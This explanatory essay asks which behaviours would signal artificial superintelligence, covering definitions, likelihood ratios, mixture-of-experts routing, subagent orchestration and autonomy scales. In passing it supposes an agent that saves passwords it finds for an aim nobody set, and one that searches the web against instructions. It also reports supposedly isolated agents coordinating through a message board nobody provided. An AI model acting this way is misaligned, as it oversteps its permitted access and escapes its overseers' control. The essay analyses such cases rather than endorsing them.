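# Behaviour That Would Signal Artificial Superintelligence

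## What is superintelligence, and what makes a behaviour a sign of it?

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical machine intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. Writers on AI have discussed the idea since the 1960s, and some people now publicly claim that such a machine already exists. No instrument measures a system's intelligence directly, so people have to judge these claims by looking for behaviour that a superintelligence would show and less intelligent systems do not.

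The following sections examine the view that we can conclude an AI system is superintelligent if its subsystems begin to act together although no prompt, program or operator called for it. A subsystem can be anything from a component of one neural network to a separately running copy of the whole model, and a modern AI system usually has several. Whether this uninstructed coordination would show superintelligence depends partly on what the word "superintelligence" means, and people have used it for rather different things.

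### The definitions

The idea traces back to the mathematician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965), Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he expected it to design even better machines.

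The definition most widely used today comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*). Another definition, written for a political purpose, appears in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The petition concerns AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public supports it, and now has over 71,000 signatures.

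These three definitions differ over whom the machine has to outperform. Good compared it with one person at a time, however clever. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) does the same, comparing it with "the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom's 2014 definition refers only to "humans", but later in the same book he treats parity with the combined intellect of all humanity as a further milestone, and he keeps the term "strong superintelligence" for a system vastly beyond that. The institute's phrase "all humans" can mean each person individually or everyone working together. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the stricter standard in *Superintelligent*, a 2016 reference entry, which supposes that no human or human group can improve on the machine's estimates or plans. The difference matters in practice because a machine could out-think the best living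 chemist about chemistry and the best lawyer about law, and still lose to a firm of ten thousand specialists.

The definitions also differ in breadth. Good wrote of "all" intellectual activities and Bostrom of "virtually all domains". Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's own press release, uses "most cognitive tasks", which is much weaker than the "essentially all" in the statement itself. A system that beat everybody at 60% of tasks and failed at the rest would qualify under the press release's wording but none of the others. Bostrom's 1998 paper also lists scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields, so a system that was brilliant only at mathematics and programming would not meet his definition.

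Definitions usually say that a superintelligence outperforms humans "far", "greatly" or "significantly", but few quantify the margin. One exception is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts AI progress. It defines an artificial superintelligence as an AI that leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. An AI that only matches the top experts across these tasks reaches a separate, lower milestone. For example, if the median professional scores 100 at a task and the best human scores 150, the threshold is 250. This assumes that equal differences in score represent equal steps in ability. If equal ratios do instead, the threshold is about 338. Some tasks leave no room for a margin. Perfect play at noughts and crosses, for instance, only draws against a competent opponent. Yudkowsky therefore accepts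 optimal performance at tasks where nobody can do better.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this trouble with scales is fundamental to the concept. To rank systems from less to more intelligent, someone has to divide thinking into types of task, give each type a weight and combine the results. Another person could choose different types and weights, with equal justification, and get a different ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange intelligence", far above people at some things and below them at others, and they would drop the progression from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence. Their objection is strong against any claim that a lopsided system is superintelligent on balance. It is weaker against the extreme case, because a system that led in every domain would rank first whatever the weights. A little of the difficulty remains if the definition says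 "virtually all" domains, since someone must still decide which failures are too minor to count.

The level below superintelligence is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches human performance across most or all cognitive tasks. The standard for human performance also varies between definitions. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The charter of the AI company OpenAI describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in a survey of definitions by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR also describes a scale from Google DeepMind whose highest level of AGI, "Superhuman", means outperforming 100% of skilled humans. AGI at that level is close to superintelligence, which differs mostly in outperforming humans by a wider margin.

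### Three forms

Bostrom's book also distinguishes three ways an intellect could be superintelligent. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, briefly explains each.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Digital components can run about ten million times faster than neurons, so the idea is plausible as engineering. Wilks (2019) objected that speed is hard to relate to any advance in intelligence, because enough parallel hardware can always increase it. The objection is reasonable for single answers, since a fast mind of ordinary quality just gives ordinary answers sooner. It is weaker for long projects, because a mind that does a century of ordinary work in a week can try, discard and revise far more than any person.

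A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. According to the guide's summary, it need not be better or faster at the things people already do. This does not fit well with a general definition that covers virtually all domains.

The collective form, in which many smaller intellects interact, is closest to the claim about subsystems. It does best at work that splits into parts, and it improves when someone adds more intellects or organises them better. The number of parts is a poor measure of it. In the guide's example of searching for a fact on the internet, a person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. Communication between the parts also adds overhead.

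The standard for a collective is also unusually high. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *collective superintelligence* requires the whole to vastly outstrip "any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. It must therefore outperform existing collectives, including the scientific community, and not just a single clever person. Bostrom had earlier refused to count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences. He granted that they can do things no individual can, but he did not regard them as intellects, and he noted that a single brain does far better in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". So a group of AI copies that divided up a job and completed it would have the structure of a collective superintelligence but might not perform well enough to be one.

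Bostrom expected that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. Until then, they would show different signs. A very fast mind would be recognisable by how quickly it finished tasks, and a qualitatively better one by results that experts could not have reached. Either might run as a single process, with no separate copies to coordinate.

### Features, capabilities, dispositions and indicators

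These definitions do not include acting without being asked. Bostrom's 1998 paper explicitly leaves open how a superintelligence works, including whether it is one computer or "an ensemble of networked computers" and whether it is conscious. It helps to distinguish four notions when deciding which behaviours are signs of superintelligence.

A *defining feature* is one that a system must have to be superintelligent. In every definition above, that feature is superior performance across a wide range of domains. A *capability* is something a system can do under suitable conditions, whether or not it ever does. A *disposition* is something it tends to do unless told otherwise. An *indicator*, or sign, is an observable behaviour that someone offers as evidence of superintelligence.

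Uninstructed coordination requires subsystems that can exchange information and fit their actions together, which is a capability, and that tend to do so without being asked, which is a disposition. A superintelligence might have the capability without the disposition and do nothing until someone typed a question, so the behaviour is not a defining feature of superintelligence. Ants also coordinate without instruction, and they are not superintelligent. Uninstructed coordination is therefore at most an indicator, and its value depends on how closely it correlates with superintelligence.

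Such correlations do not always carry over from one kind of mind to another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of IQ tests, on which language models already score above the human average, though hardly anyone concludes that the models have general intelligence to match. Skill at these puzzles may go with a broader set of abilities in people, but the correlation holds, at best, within one species. The same caution applies to initiative. A new employee who got three departments to cooperate without being asked would impress an employer, because among people that usually takes some grasp of the whole business. Researchers would need to test whether it takes the same grasp among copies of a language model.

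### The likelihood ratio

Probability theory has a simple rule for how far a piece of evidence should move an opinion:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 99. The prior odds are a person's odds before seeing the behaviour, and the posterior odds are the odds the person should hold afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the behaviour if the system is superintelligent, divided by its probability if the system is not.

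To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose that 100 of 10,000 AI systems are superintelligent, so the prior for any one of them is 1%. Two signs each appear in 99% of the superintelligent systems. Among the other 9,900 systems, 90% show the "common" sign and 1% show the "rare" one.

| | Common sign | Rare sign |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent systems that show it | 99 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
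| Other systems that show it | 8,910 of 9,900 | 99 of 9,900 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.1 | 99 |
| Probability of superintelligence if the sign appears | about 1.1% | 50% |
| Probability of superintelligence if the sign is absent | about 0.1% | about 0.01% |

Nearly every superintelligence would show both signs. Even so, seeing the common one barely changes the probability that a system is superintelligent, while seeing the rare one raises it from 1% to 50%. The difference comes from how often other systems show each sign, so that has to be considered along with whether a superintelligence would show it.

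A *false positive* is a case in which the sign appears without superintelligence. The common sign produces 8,910 of them and the rare sign 99. Even with the rare sign, half of the systems that show it are not superintelligent, because ordinary systems so heavily outnumber superintelligences. A *false negative* is a superintelligence that does not show the sign, and each of the two signs has one. A sign can also have few false positives but many false negatives. For example, a sign might appear in 10% of superintelligences and 0.1% of other systems. Its likelihood ratio would be 100, making it about as strong evidence as the rare sign when it appears, but it would miss 90 of the 100 superintelligences. Uninstructed coordination could be such a sign if most superintelligences did only what people asked of them.

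In the bottom row of the table, the absence of the common sign cuts the probability by a factor of about ten, although its presence is almost no evidence. Yudkowsky's definition implies a similar asymmetry. If a superintelligence pursues some goal, no human should be able to point to a plan that serves the goal better. When someone can, Yudkowsky concludes by default that a superintelligence would not act as supposed. A run of visibly better human plans would therefore be strong evidence that a system is not superintelligent. Failing to find a better plan would be only weak evidence that it is, since people cannot improve on the moves of a good chess program either. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that bizarre mistakes do not by themselves show a lack of outstanding general intelligence. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's view, because general intelligence comes in degrees and a system could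 have a great deal of it and still make a strange blunder, but such a blunder is hard to reconcile with superiority in every domain.

The result depends heavily on the prior. With a prior of one in a million instead of 1%, the rare sign raises the probability to only about one in ten thousand. If the prior is exactly zero, no evidence can raise it. According to Gizmodo's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we*..., Good gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could still learn from any new evidence.

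In real cases, these percentages aren't known. Nobody has a sample of known superintelligences, so the numerator of the likelihood ratio has to come from theory. The denominator is easier to estimate, because researchers can observe existing AI systems and count how often they show the behaviour. The count should include the most capable systems available, since a behaviour that separates a strong model from a weak one may still fail to separate a superintelligence from an AGI. To count cases of uninstructed coordination, researchers must first decide which events qualify, and that depends on what the subsystems are and what it takes for one of them to act with another.

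## What does it mean for an AI to operate across its own subsystems?

An AI product has parts at several levels, so the claim that an AI "operates across its own subsystems" can mean several things. Components inside one neural network may combine their results, or the network may use other software around it. A model may also start copies of itself to divide up a task, or separately running copies may interact although nobody set them up to. Engineers build most of these arrangements on purpose, so the claim can be true without describing anything unusual.

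### Parts of one neural network

A large language model is a neural network, a long series of calculations on lists of numbers. The model splits text into word fragments (tokens) and represents each one as a list. Each list passes through many layers of calculations, which adjust it until the model can predict the next token.

Many recent models include "mixture-of-experts" layers. An expert is a block of the network with its own learned numbers, and one layer may have anything from a few experts to several hundred. A small component, the router, gives every expert a score for each token. The layer then runs only the experts with the highest scores and adds up their weighted outputs:

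output = g₁ × E₁(x) + g₂ × E₂(x) + ...

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token, E₁(x) is expert 1's output for x, and g₁ is expert 1's weight. The weight is zero for any expert the router does not select.

Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two per token. For the token "bank", the router scores them 2.1, 0.3, 1.0 and −0.5, so it picks experts 1 and 3. In one common version, the layer raises e to the power of each chosen score, which gives about 8.17 and 2.72, then divides each result by their total to get weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. If expert 1 outputs (4, 2) and expert 3 outputs (8, −2), the layer's output is 0.75 × (4, 2) + 0.25 × (8, −2) = (5, 1). The layer doesn't run experts 2 and 4 for this token, though the router may choose them for the next.

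A mixture-of-experts model is designed to save computation by running only a few of its experts at a time, though it can store a great deal across all of them. The router learns how to score the experts during training, and the experts rarely correspond to subjects such as law or chemistry.

Users don't tell a mixture-of-experts network which experts to use, so in a loose sense it coordinates its parts without instruction from the user many times in every answer. But the instructions come from its designers, who wrote the program that selects two experts and sums their outputs. Models far below human level route tokens in the same way, so this behaviour is useless as a sign of superintelligence.

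Experts in the same layer also exchange nothing while they work, and affect each other only through the sum that later layers receive. A shared workspace, where many parts of a network can use the same information, would integrate those parts more closely. Gurnee and colleagues reported finding a shared internal workspace in July 2026. Such a workspace would help explain how a model combines information within a single answer, but it would not be evidence that the model had begun to direct anything outside itself.

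The word "workspace" also appears in global workspace theory, which holds that the brain has many specialised processes working in parallel, and that a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a limited workspace that broadcasts it to all of them. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole. On either theory, integration among parts could indicate consciousness in an AI.

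The claim that integration indicates consciousness is different from the claim that it indicates superintelligence. A simple animal might be conscious without being clever, and a superintelligence might not be conscious, so evidence for one cannot simply count as evidence for the other. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) treats consciousness and intelligence as separate in principle, although it finds that many proposed indicators of consciousness overlap with features that general intelligence needs. It also shows how little agreement there is about the evidence. In its illustrative calculations, the probability that current language models have the capacity for consciousness runs from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on which theories a person favours and how they read the indicators. The paper presents this spread as a test of the assumptions,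 not a measured range.

### Parts of a product

A language model by itself only produces text. To search the web or run a calculation, it writes a request in a set format. The surrounding program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model can take into account at one time. Memory can work similarly, with the program saving notes to a file and adding them back to the context later.

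A product can connect many of these parts. Claude Science, a research workbench from the AI company Anthropic, combines the company's Claude models with more than 60 scientific databases and connectors, as Buntz (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now*. According to Anthropic, it can also set up the software it needs and manage computing on a laptop, a laboratory's cluster or on-demand graphics processors (GPUs). One question from a scientist could therefore lead to database searches, new code and a job on a remote machine with no further instruction. Engineers provided each connection and described its purpose to the model, so these steps may show less initiative than they appear to.

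Some products also have a router that chooses between whole models, separate from the router inside a mixture-of-experts layer. Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, a model released in November 2026, describes one. If the model's safeguards flag a cybersecurity question, most Claude applications automatically pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and they pass flagged biology questions to Opus 5. Companies that build their own software on Fable 5.2 have to configure this fallback themselves.

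A model's internal state can trigger a switch to another model without the user asking for it. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a probe that reads Opus 5's internal activations (the numbers it computes along the way) on every request. A safety rule that people wrote in advance still determines what happens.

Switching models makes it harder to say what "the AI" is. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose argument Chandaria and colleagues summarise, distinguishes the model from the hardware instance that runs it and from the "thread", which is tied to the memory and context of one conversation. When several models serve a single conversation, he thinks the user is best understood as talking to the thread. On this view, Opus 4.8 is part of the system the user is talking to. Someone who identifies the AI with Fable 5.2 would call Opus 4.8 a second system. The same event can therefore count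 as coordination within one AI or between two, but it is equally difficult either way.

### Subagents

A subagent is a copy of an AI system's model, or a different model, that the system starts to do part of its task. Starting one is much like using any other tool. The orchestrator, the model or program that divides up the work, writes a prompt, and the surrounding software opens a new session with that prompt. The subagent typically works in its own context and returns its result as text.

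Suppose a user asks which of twenty cities charges pensioners least for a monthly travel pass. The orchestrator first makes a plan. It needs the price, the qualifying age and any residence rule for each city, and it splits the cities into four groups of five.

It then delegates by writing a prompt for each of four subagents. Each prompt needs a clear goal, an exact task description and limits. Anthropic's engineers found when they built the Claude Research system that subagents otherwise repeat each other's work or get lost in details (t3n's *Das Claude-Kollektiv* summarises their account). If all four prompts were just "find pensioner fares", every subagent might start with London.

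Next, the orchestrator collects the results and looks for gaps. If one subagent has returned annual prices, the orchestrator can convert them or ask again. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* reports that Claude Research used a memory module to help combine its results, and that the lead agent in the original version had to wait for all its subagents to finish before continuing.

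Finally, something has to check the answer, and a fresh copy of the model often does this better than the one that wrote it. In experiments by Lance Martin of Anthropic, reported in the newsletter kenhuangus, checkers with their own context caught around 73% of the faults he had planted, while a model that criticised its own work in the same context caught between 7% and 33%. The newsletter's explanation is that the model that wrote the work still has its reasoning in context, while the separate checker has only the work and the marking criteria. This is plausible, and it doesn't require any special intelligence in the group.

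Several agents working together can perform much better than one. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's internal tests, Claude Research beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. It also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and the number of tokens explained about 80% of the differences in performance, so much of the gain may come from using more computation. The model also mattered. Upgrading to the newer Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the token budget of Sonnet 3.7 did.

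### The scale of current runs

Anthropic's engineers thought this method suited programming less well, because the steps of a programming job often depend on one another. But by 2026 some of the largest runs were programming projects. They succeeded partly because people had arranged the job so that many copies could work on it at once.

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, and now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how he moved Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. He estimates that this would have taken a small team of engineers a full year. With Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, he ran about 50 workflows over 11 days, mostly on a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. For the main translation, 64 copies of Claude worked in four groups of 16 and wrote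 about 1,300 lines per minute at the peak.

Each workflow was a loop in which one copy wrote a piece of code, at least two others reviewed it, and then a copy applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code and had instructions to assume it was wrong. In one case, a reviewer noticed that the program would release the same memory twice, an error the Rust compiler had not caught.

Sumner did much of the coordinating himself. The copies of Claude did an enormous amount of work, but within a structure that he had designed and kept repairing. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days he watched the output and had Claude change the loop when something went wrong. He also had a test suite with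 a million checks, which worked on the new version because the tests were written in a third language.

People have also tried leaving the copies alone for longer. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents work on shared code without active human intervention. Their task was to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000, they had produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. Carlini had still chosen the goal, and whether Linux compiles is an unusually clear test of success.

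By the autumn, the number of subagents had grown a lot. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can coordinate "hundreds or even more than a thousand subagents". One of its engineers asked the model to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 ran more than 1,000 subagents for eight days to write, test and review the code. The resulting system starts up on a laptop and has a windowed interface, file storage and an installer. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* gives a similar account. Both articles rely on Anthropic's description of its own product.

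A team of about the same size rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. Mediasat reports that this took 30 hours, while an earlier research version of Claude had needed 11 days. The improvement is striking, but the team was translating a proof mathematicians already had, and a computer could check every step.

A protein-design run by Claude is the better example of how much can follow from a prompt. Citrini Research, an investment research firm, worked with Anthropic and an unreleased Claude model to design proteins that might stick to the toxins in scorpion venom. *Citrini Therapeutics* (2026) describes how the firm prompted Claude and found the next morning that the work was nearly done. Overnight, Claude had started more than 300 subagents, which used more than 300 GPUs to design and score candidates.

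The prompt was about 35 pages long. It set out the target toxins, design constraints, evaluation tools, rules for filtering candidates and information the laboratory would need, according to 赵, in *3个月，5个“门外汉”，20万美元预算，Claude加持！*. Claude read the literature, ran the design software and managed the computing. Under human supervision, it also emailed a scientist at the manufacturer to ask which designs were feasible, and used the reply in its later work. The first 180 designs took five human messages in all, according to Thompson (2024), in *Alan’s ASI indicators (first 50)*, a running checklist of proposed signs of superintelligence. The run can therefore fairly be described as starting from "one prompt", though that prompt was more like a research plan than a request.

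The results were good but not superhuman. Claude generated 318,484 designs, and 211 candidates went to outside laboratories, including a final 31 that the team had helped to add. Seventeen of the 211 bound to their targets, covering four of the five toxins, according to Infobae's *Una firma de inversión aseguró que la IA de Anthropic diseñó un*... (2026), which cites Anthropic's technical paper. Nobody had yet tested whether any of the proteins neutralises venom in cells or animals. Andreas Hougaard Laustsen-Kiel, an antibody specialist at the Technical University of Denmark, said that finding something that binds to these toxins is relatively easy, but turning it into a medicine is the hard part.

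Runs like these are becoming common for some kinds of work. Nouri (2026), in *The rise and fall of Fable*, thinks fairly hands-off orchestration gives some of the best results on isolated problems with clear success criteria, while many engineers still plan and review larger projects themselves. The number of subagents depends mostly on how well a job divides and how much computing someone will pay for.

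### What is left to explain

Routing between experts, calling tools, switching models and running subagents from an orchestrator are routine engineering. In each case, someone specified how the parts connect, even if no one chose the particular expert or wrote the particular prompt.

Delegation is less clear-cut when the user has not asked for it. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 is better than earlier models at delegating to subagents without instruction. A user who asks for a report might find that the model has started six subagents to write it. The model has chosen how to do the job, which is one of several levels of autonomy. But the software has to offer a way to start subagents, and developers can train a model to recognise when they help. An observer who saw only the six subagents could not tell whether the model had picked a clever method or followed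 a habit from training.

Separately running copies that nobody meant to connect need the most explanation. A company may run many copies of a model at once for different users, and researchers often do the same for testing. The copies have the same learned numbers, but each has its own context and normally no access to what the others are doing. To interact, they need a channel that one can write to and another can read, such as a folder, a code repository or a website. Text from the first copy then becomes part of the second copy's context and can change what it does.

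Such interactions can be accidental. About two minutes into the full Bun run, one Claude used a command that puts unfinished changes aside, another used the command that brings them back, and then one used a command that discards them. The copies were sharing a folder without coordinating, and they kept disrupting each other's work. Sumner fixed this by having Claude add a ban on those commands to the workflow's instructions.

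Copies of a model can also act alike without any contact, because they share the same weights and tend to give similar answers to similar prompts. If a hundred copies all gave a new file the same odd name, they might seem to have agreed on it. Blocking every channel between them and running the task again could test this. If the odd name still appears everywhere, communication did not produce it.

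Uninstructed coordination needs more than either of these. The copies have to use a channel that nobody provided for the purpose, and blocking it should stop the joint action. The best-known candidate is the message board that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents used in July 2026. An explanation of such a case has to cover how the copies found the channel, why they used it and what they gained from each other's messages. The answers may be fairly mundane, because developers now train models to hand work to other copies and read what those copies write, and a model trained this way might do the same wherever it can leave a note. Even these copies usually have a task from someone, so their behaviour can partly follow from the instructions and partly go beyond them.

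## What separates acting without instruction from ordinary automation?

An act can be "uninstructed" in at least four senses: nobody specified the step, nobody specified the method, nobody set the goal, or the act went against instructions. AI agents, which take actions as well as producing text, choose their own steps and methods all the time, but a goal that nobody set is much harder to explain.

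### Four meanings of "uninstructed"

A step here is a single action, such as opening a file. A method is the overall way of doing the job, such as dividing it among four workers. The table applies the first three meanings to five cases.

| | Did someone specify the step? | The method? | The goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled backup | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data centre that adds servers | Yes, through a rule | Yes | Yes |
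| Agent that picks a tool | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Agent that decides to start subagents | No | No | Yes |
| Agent with an aim nobody gave it | No | No | No |

A scheduled backup copies a folder at 2 a.m. every night. The computer is following the instructions of a person who chose the folder, the time and the destination, though it seems to act by itself because nobody is at the keyboard.

The data centre is a slightly harder case. Suppose engineers set a target load of 60% per server. If ten servers are running at 90%, the software calculates that it needs 10 × 90 ÷ 60 = 15 servers and starts five more. Nobody ordered those five servers, but engineers wrote the rule, and anyone who knew the load could have worked out the result beforehand, so this is still ordinary automation. Programs with conditions and loops can be ordinary automation too. For example, a robot arm can remove a nut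 by turning it, pulling, and repeating until the nut comes free, even if the programmer doesn't know how many turns this will take.

An agent that picks a tool has more freedom than a program that follows fixed steps. Asked for Malta's population density, it might search for the population and the area, then use a calculator. Engineers supplied and described both tools, but nobody wrote a rule requiring those steps in that order for this question. A detailed prompt may still have specified the method.

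An agent that decides to start subagents has chosen its method too, but the subagents have instructions, because the agent writes a prompt for each one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. In the paper's example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot then becomes the user of a specialist medical agent. A subagent that does what its prompt asks is therefore following instructions, even if no human wrote them. Subagents would be acting without instruction if they began trading results through a channel that nobody had set up for them.

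An agent has an aim of its own only if it pursues something that doesn't help with the assigned job. This would be true if a user asked an agent to tidy some code and it also saved the passwords it found for some later purpose that nobody had set. Intermediate goals can look similar because the user may not have mentioned them either. For example, an agent that needs to read an article behind a login may try to open an account, but it does so to fulfil the user's request.

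Under engineers' usual definitions, people still set the system's objectives. *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (US National Academies, 2020) describes an autonomous system as one that can work out several courses of action and select one to achieve objectives that people prescribe. *What Is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026) likewise describes a system that pursues objectives its user defines.

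Any of the five can also go against instructions. If a manager emails the office to say that backups must stop, and nobody changes the schedule, the backup will still run mechanically that night, against the instruction. An agent told to stay off the web might search it anyway to finish its assigned job. An agent could also pursue its own aim without disobeying anyone, if nobody had forbidden it. Disobedience is poor evidence of intelligence, since bugs and misread prompts also cause it.

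### Scales of automation

Engineers have graded automation for decades. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles and proposed ten levels of automation. According to a human-factors text from O'Reilly, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not.

At level 1, a person does the whole task. At level 2 the computer lists options, at level 3 it also recommends one, and at level 4 it selects an action that the person may or may not carry out. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person stops it in time. From level 7 up, it does the whole job. It always reports back at level 7, reports when asked at level 8, and reports when it judges that the person should know at level 9. At level 10 it also judges whether to do the job.

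The scale measures how little a person takes part in a decision, even if the decision is trivial. A backup script that emails a report every morning is therefore at level 7, while a brilliant medical adviser that can only recommend treatments is no higher than level 4.

A single number for a system's level of automation can also hide differences between its functions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, a hospital monitor might collect and interpret readings automatically but leave treatment to a doctor.

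Critics say both models treat full automation as the goal. The STS Roundtable objects that a one-dimensional scale covers only cases where more automation means less human control, and it reports that Sheridan himself was surprised by how seriously people took his levels. The objection is fair, since a lift runs automatically but its passengers choose the floor and can stop it. *What is AI superintelligence?* (Salim, 2024) applies the same point to advanced AI, which could be highly automated and still give people a high level of control.

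Feng and colleagues avoid part of this problem by asking what role the user has. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. They then show how one agent could handle the same request at five levels of autonomy, using the example of a user who wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

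At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the research while the agent suggests search terms or completes code. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work, but the user can take over at any time. At level 3 the user is a *consultant*. The agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences, but the user can only request changes. At level 4 the user is an *approver*, who supplies a password or confirms the report's format when the agent asks. At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch but can't otherwise intervene.

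The model and tools are the same at all five levels, so on this account autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before every action, while a program that can only use a calculator has a lot of it if it processes sums all day without supervision. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones.

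Feng and colleagues also suggest measuring autonomy by running an agent without help, then adding user involvement until it passes a set threshold. The resulting grade partly reflects capability, because a weak agent that never consulted anyone would fail without help and get a lower grade, even though it had acted entirely alone.

Even the agent at level 5 starts from the user's request, so these five levels measure how freely an agent chooses its steps and methods, not whether it has a goal that nobody gave it. Sheridan and Verplank's level 10 comes closest to describing an agent with its own goal, because the computer can decide whether a job is worth doing, but people may still have told it how to judge that.

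### "Levels of AGI"

None of these scales grades how well a system performs. "Levels of AGI", the Google DeepMind scale in METR's survey of definitions, grades performance and autonomy separately. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares nine earlier accounts of AGI or similar ideas and draws six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, and should cover both breadth and quality of performance. It should include thinking tasks, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not require physical ones. It should count what a system could do, even if nobody deploys it. It should use test tasks that people value in real life and set several levels of progress rather than a single endpoint.

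The first principle means a system doesn't get a higher grade for using a team of copies of itself to produce its results. The fourth means an AI could be superintelligent even if its owners never let it act alone.

The framework has six levels of performance. A "narrow" system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and a "general" one does a wide range of non-physical tasks.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
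|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None in 2023 |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None in 2023 |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the chess computer | None in 2023 |
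| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | Artificial superintelligence: none in 2023 |

A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks. For instance, a model at the 99th percentile on 40% of tasks and the 30th on the rest would not be Competent. "Skilled adults" means people with the relevant skill, so a test of written English compares the model only with people who are fluent and literate in English. The ratings date from September 2023, so ChatGPT's rating does not show how current models would rate.

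Morris and colleagues call a general system at level 5 a superintelligence, but they don't require it to outperform humans by the wide margin in Bostrom's definition. They add that such a system might do things no human can, such as communicate with animals.

Morris and colleagues don't supply the test tasks needed to apply their framework. They expect that a system would have to pass a very high percentage of them, though probably not all. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises the lack of a fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider "narrow" and "general" too crude and propose five degrees of generality. A later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), sets out the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match, because existing tests miss some of them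 and lack robust comparisons with people.

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately from capability. They also predict what capability a system probably needs before people can deploy it successfully at each level of autonomy.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Capability that probably makes it practical |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A human does everything | None |
| 1: Tool | A human controls the task and uses AI for routine parts | Competent narrow AI |
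| 2: Consultant | AI has a substantial role, but only when a human calls on it | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | Humans and AI work as equals and coordinate goals and tasks | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, while a human gives guidance or does smaller parts | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

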